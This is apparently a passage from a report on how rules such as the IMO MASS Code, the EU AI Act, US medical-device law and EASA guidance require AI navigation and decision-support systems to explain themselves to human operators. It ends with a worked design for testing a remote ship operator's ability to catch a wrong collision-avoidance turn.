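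The interviewees were giving opinions about a way of working that hardly exists yet. Some had experience as remote operators, but the researchers would have liked to include more who were doing the job at the time. The interviews can't show whether an operator would recognise an attack, or what kind of warning would help.

The same incident needs two explanations. The security analyst needs the log entries, the affected machines and the likely technique. The master needs to know how to keep the ship safe. An invented message for the crossing watch might read: "Satellite position unreliable since 02:10. Radar unaffected so far. Disregard collision-avoidance advice, which uses the satellite position. Navigate by radar and by eye." For an operator ashore, the message would have to replace "by eye" with another source, such as a camera whose connection the analyst has checked.

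## What the law and approval bodies ask of explanations

The law often requires companies to give operators much less information than the earlier sections describe. At sea, the main text is the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it on 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July, according to National Law Review. The Code is voluntary, so its provisions state what companies "should" do.

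### Which ships the Code covers

The Code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, which are generally those of 500 gross tonnage or more. The ship must have systems that allow autonomous or remote operation, and its flag state, the country where it is registered, must have judged the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

It is unclear whether the Code covers advisory software like that on the crossing watch. IMO calls equipment autonomous if it can determine "control actions" without human intervention under specified conditions. Control actions include acquiring information, analysing it, making decisions and carrying them out, the same four stages that van de Merwe and colleagues use. Read literally, this definition covers software that works out a turn and leaves the officer to make it. But according to the preamble, enhanced automation alone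 doesn't make a ship a MASS, and a flag state could reasonably treat an adviser on a fully crewed bridge as one more piece of equipment. The Code is therefore most useful to operators ashore and to officers on ships whose software steers.

### Reasons or status

Under the Code, crew and remote operators should be able to understand and interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate" and override it. Before they take control, they should have "ample time and sufficient information" to build situation awareness. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system and immediate. The master should receive alerts at all times and be able to intervene, whether on board or ashore.

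One clause recommends that software be "transparent and explainable" for all decision-making processes. The stated purpose is for relevant personnel to understand the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and documents. This describes a global explanation rather than one that gives an officer a reason for every turn. The clause on controllability recommends that operators be able to verify the system's behaviour at any time, and that the software help them with "timely indicators of task status".

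The provisions on alerts come closest to requiring the system to give a reason. An audible alert should direct the operator to a display that shows, on request, at least the cause of the alert and related information for decision support. The Code gives the example of an alarm for a dangerous target, which should appear where the operator handles collision avoidance. On the crossing watch, an operator should therefore be able to find out that the cargo ship set off the alarm. No provision clearly requires the system to show why it chose 30 degrees to starboard over a smaller turn. The navigation system should make "all analysis accessible as necessary". A flag state could interpret this to include the comparison with other manoeuvres, but it could also accept much less.

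The provisions on status are more specific. A remote operator should know the state of the data link, which systems can be controlled and from where, and when conditions exceed the ship's approved limits. Van de Merwe left open whether the supervisor or the system should detect when limits are exceeded. The Code assigns this to both, since each autonomous system should also be able to detect whether it is within its own design limits.

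Accident investigators get more information than operators do. The ship's logs should let them reconstruct a complete record of operations, including automated decisions, and the company should keep the data for at least 30 days. An investigator might later learn why a ship turned, even if the operator could see only that it was turning.

The explainability clause is also difficult to test. In the part of the Code on navigation and remote operation, a ship can meet a requirement by meeting all the "expected performances" attached to it. The explainability clause is in an earlier part, which consists of principles and has no expected performances. Of the elements in the requirement template for officers' needs, the clause includes a vague user ("relevant personnel") and some general content, but no trigger, time limit or pass criterion.

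### The path to a binding code

The Maritime Safety Committee has not yet decided how the trial period for the voluntary Code will work. Its next session, MSC 112, is due in December 2026. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026), that session is to re-establish a working group, which will develop a framework for the trial, called an "experience-building phase". Governments and companies would then apply the Code and report what they find. Work on a binding version is planned for 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Governments would also have to amend SOLAS to give the Code legal force.

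The trial period could show whether operators need reasons as well as status, but only if companies collect the right data. In the opinion article *The MASS Code*, Ramidi (2026) recommends that shipowners document near misses, how often operators intervene, communications failures and false alarms. These records would show when an operator stepped in, but not what the operator knew at the time. To learn whether operators needed reasons, companies would also have to save what was on the display before each intervention and each failure to intervene.

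Until 2032, national authorities can set their own conditions. The US Coast Guard issued a work instruction on unmanned vessels on 1 June 2026, summarised in National Law Review. Under this instruction, owners and operators should have a statement explaining how the vessel and its operator will comply with the COLREGs, especially on lookout, manoeuvring, navigation and lights. The statement is for the official who oversees the operation, and an operator supervising a turn would learn little from it.

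Flag states may let recognised organisations, usually classification societies, issue the Code's certificates. Classification societies are companies that set technical standards for ships and inspect them. DNV, one of the largest, has published a guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships and, in 2023, a recommended practice for assuring systems that use AI. Under the recommended practice, claims about a system should be backed by evidence. This suits explanations well because a simulator trial can support or refute a claim such as "the officer can tell which ship the system is avoiding", though somebody still has to decide that this claim needs evidence.

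*From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, published by IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers, describes this as the harder step. Liam Talbot, who co-chairs the institute's group on autonomous ships, argues that engineers should be able to trace each requirement from its intent to the functions that satisfy it, the evidence, and the organisation that accepts the evidence. If every supplier, classification society and regulator does this separately, the industry may end up with incompatible interpretations. When assessing explanations under the same clause, one society might accept a manual while another demands a trial with operators.

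### The European Union's AI Act

Many of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide instructions covering the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

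Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) summarises the article as requiring human oversight to prevent undue reliance. The legal text requires only awareness of over-reliance, which is weaker because people can know about the tendency and still over-rely. A supplier might satisfy the duty with a page of training material, even if a trial would show that operators accept most wrong advice.

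An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate.

Even then, Articles 13 and 14 will probably not protect a ship's officer directly. The Act groups marine equipment with aircraft, trains and cars, which are regulated under separate laws. The two articles don't apply directly to these products, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes technical rules under those laws. EU law on marine equipment mainly concerns items that international treaties require ships to carry, such as radar, so an advisory program that no treaty requires might not count as marine equipment. The articles would then apply only if the program fell under one of the Act's high-risk uses, and the entry on infrastructure covers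 road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity but not shipping.

Security analysts are in a similar position. The Act's list covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

### Can explanation methods satisfy the Act?

Dhaini and colleagues put this question to eight experts in law, compliance and technology between December 2024 and March 2025, after contacting 50 people. All eight were based in Europe and had at least five years' experience, and two were research scientists who specialise in explainable AI for language.

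The participants mostly thought that explanations have to fit the user and the field, but that the Act doesn't specify what would be enough. One pointed out that it doesn't define what counts as transparent or interpretable. Another said that SHAP and similar tools are too technical for most users, and hospital staff did have trouble reading SHAP plots. Several feared that companies would respond to vague duties with superficial explanations, "just to meet regulations", as one put it. Participants suggested rules for each sector, clearer standards, and regulatory sandboxes where companies can test ways of complying under supervision.

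Two participants described a conflict between accuracy and interpretability, and one called it fundamental. The conflict arises when a supplier has to replace a complex model with a simpler one, but not with every method. Jose and colleagues' planner chose the same manoeuvres whether or not a separate step explained them, so explaining them did not reduce its performance. The Act doesn't require a simple model. Dhaini and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of software that monitors students during exams, which showed how a supplier could provide transparency and human oversight even when the decisions were not inherently interpretable.

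The interviews show what worries people who have to apply the Act, but not whether any explanation method would comply with it. Nobody tested an explanation against Article 13, none of the eight interviewees had a job like a ship's officer's or a doctor's, and the interviews took place before the 2026 amendment. The more specific legal analysis that Dhaini and colleagues cite found that current techniques often fall short of European and German legal expectations, particularly on fidelity to the model and estimates of confidence.

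### American medicine and European aviation

In the US, explaining its recommendations can help decision-support software avoid regulation as a medical device. Since 2016, the law has excluded some of this software from the definition of a device if it meets several conditions, including that health professionals can independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that fails this test can still reach hospitals, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regulate it as a device and require evidence that it is safe and effective.

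Under the FDA's guidance on the test, developers should describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the logic, the underlying data and the validation results. The software should also flag the patient's missing or unusual data. The guidance treats software for urgent decisions as outside the exemption, because a clinician wouldn't have time to review its reasons. A sepsis alert would therefore normally count as a device. So would the program that read the breathless man's chest X-ray, however good its explanations, because another condition of the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images.

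This arrangement partly settles the dispute between supporters of validation and explanation. When clinicians can check the reasons, the law relies on their judgement, and otherwise the FDA can ask for evidence about the software. The weakness is that the test is met if clinicians can review the basis for the advice, even if they don't. The experiments with heatmaps and biased models suggest that many would accept wrong advice even when given an explanation.

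The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detail on the explanations themselves. Its guidance on machine learning, published in 2024, separates the explanations that users need during operations from those that developers, certifiers and investigators need. For users, the company seeking approval should:

- identify which outputs need an explanation, and present it clearly;
- choose a level of detail and a moment that suit the task and its urgency;
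- let the user ask for more;
- show that the explanation is valid, and indicate how reliable the output is.

The guidance isn't binding, but it covers when an explanation should be given and whether it is true, which the other three regimes mostly leave open. A company could meet the timing objective by giving an air traffic controller two headings right away and the full reasons after the shift, which is close to what the eight controllers asked for.

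| Rules | Who must understand | What | When | How a company shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASS Code (voluntary) | Crew, remote operators and the master | The system's outputs, status and limits, and the cause of an alert | During operation, with ample time to take over; causes of alerts on request | Documents, simulations, full-scale tests and surveys, accepted by the flag state or a recognised organisation |
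| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The organisation that uses the system, and the people who oversee it | How to interpret the output, the system's limits, and the risk of overreliance | Before use, through instructions, and during use | The supplier's assessment before sale, with an independent assessor for some products |
| US device law (a condition for exemption) | The health professional | The basis of each recommendation | Before acting on it | The developer judges whether the software qualifies, and the FDA can disagree |
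| EASA guidance (not binding) | The pilot, controller or other user | The explanations that the company has found necessary, and how reliable the output is | At a moment that fits the urgency, with more on request | Evidence presented to the agency during approval |

### Testing one clause

The MASS Code's clause on human oversight lists three human abilities: to understand the system's outputs, to verify its decisions, and to intervene. Because these are human abilities, a flag state can't check them by reading documents and needs a trial with remote operators.

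Suppose the ship on the crossing watch now has no crew, and an operator ashore supervises software that steers it. As in the earlier example, the cargo ship has slowed to 8 knots but the software still assumes 16, so its turn to 030° cuts the closest point of approach (CPA) from 1.2 miles to about 0.5. Radar shows the true speed. If the operator puts the ship back on its northerly course *t* hours after the turn, the result is

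CPA = (17.2 − 84.9*t*) / 14.4 miles, for the first ten minutes or so.

An operator who reverses the turn within two minutes still passes a mile from the cargo ship. If the operator waits four and a half minutes, the distance falls to three-quarters of a mile. These figures assume that the ship turns instantly and the data link has no delay, so the operator would have less time in practice.

| Ability | What the tester measures | A misleading result to avoid |
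|---|---|---|
| Understand the outputs | With the display still on, whether the operator can state which ship the system is avoiding, what it will do next, and which speed it assumes | Blanking the screen, which would test memory as well |
| Verify decisions | The share of wrong turns that the operator rejects, and the share of sound turns | Counting only the first, since an operator who rejects everything would pass |
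| Intervene | The CPA that results from the operator's action | Counting any override as a success, even a late one |

The sound turns come from the same encounter, but with the cargo ship really travelling at 16 knots. In that version, an operator who reverses the turn at once passes only half a mile away. Operators must not know which version they have been given, and most of the other encounters should be uneventful, so that nobody expects an error every few minutes. Ramidi also recommends using simulations with faulty sensors and broken communications to assess how well operators decide, when they intervene and how well they recover.

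The tester also needs a threshold, which the clause doesn't provide. Suppose the flag state wants to be 95% confident that at least 90% of trained operators would handle the wrong turn safely. If the true share were only 90%, the chance that all 29 operators in a test would succeed is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. A test with 29 operators and no failures would therefore be enough. A test that allows one failure needs 46 operators.

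The Code's general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, which suggests a different threshold. The tester could run the same encounter with officers on an ordinary simulated bridge and compare the two groups. If 90% succeed in both settings, the test would need about 110 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the remote operators' success rate is less than ten percentage points lower. Few developers will test 220 people for one clause, so flag states will probably have to accept weaker evidence or pool results from several companies.

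According to the Code's annex on approval, simulation should not replace full-scale testing, and the test plan should consider incorrect and unexpected inputs. Deliberately steering a real ship towards another would be reckless, so a tester could take the ship to empty water, feed a simulated cargo ship into its navigation system, and let the operator ashore respond through the real data link. This would reveal delays that a simulator might leave out.

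A ship could pass all these tests without displaying any reasons for its decisions. If operators catch the wrong turn using only a radar picture and a planned track, the company has met the human oversight clause. The clause doesn't specify whether the remedy for a missed turn is an explanation, a better alarm or fewer ships per operator.

Testers can check whether a displayed reason is true without involving operators. Suppose the system explains that it is turning to 030° to avoid a cargo ship. The tester removes the ship from the data and runs the planner again. If the planner still turns to 030°, the ship was not the reason, or at least not the only one. Software can repeat this check on thousands of recorded encounters and compare each explanation with the planner's logged calculations.

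That also helps with updates. Under the Code, a ship needs an additional survey after major changes to its autonomous systems, including software updates that may affect stability or compatibility. A company that updates its planner every month can't bring in 29 operators each time. It could rerun the automatic check after every update and repeat the trial with people when the display changes or the system starts making a new kind of decision.
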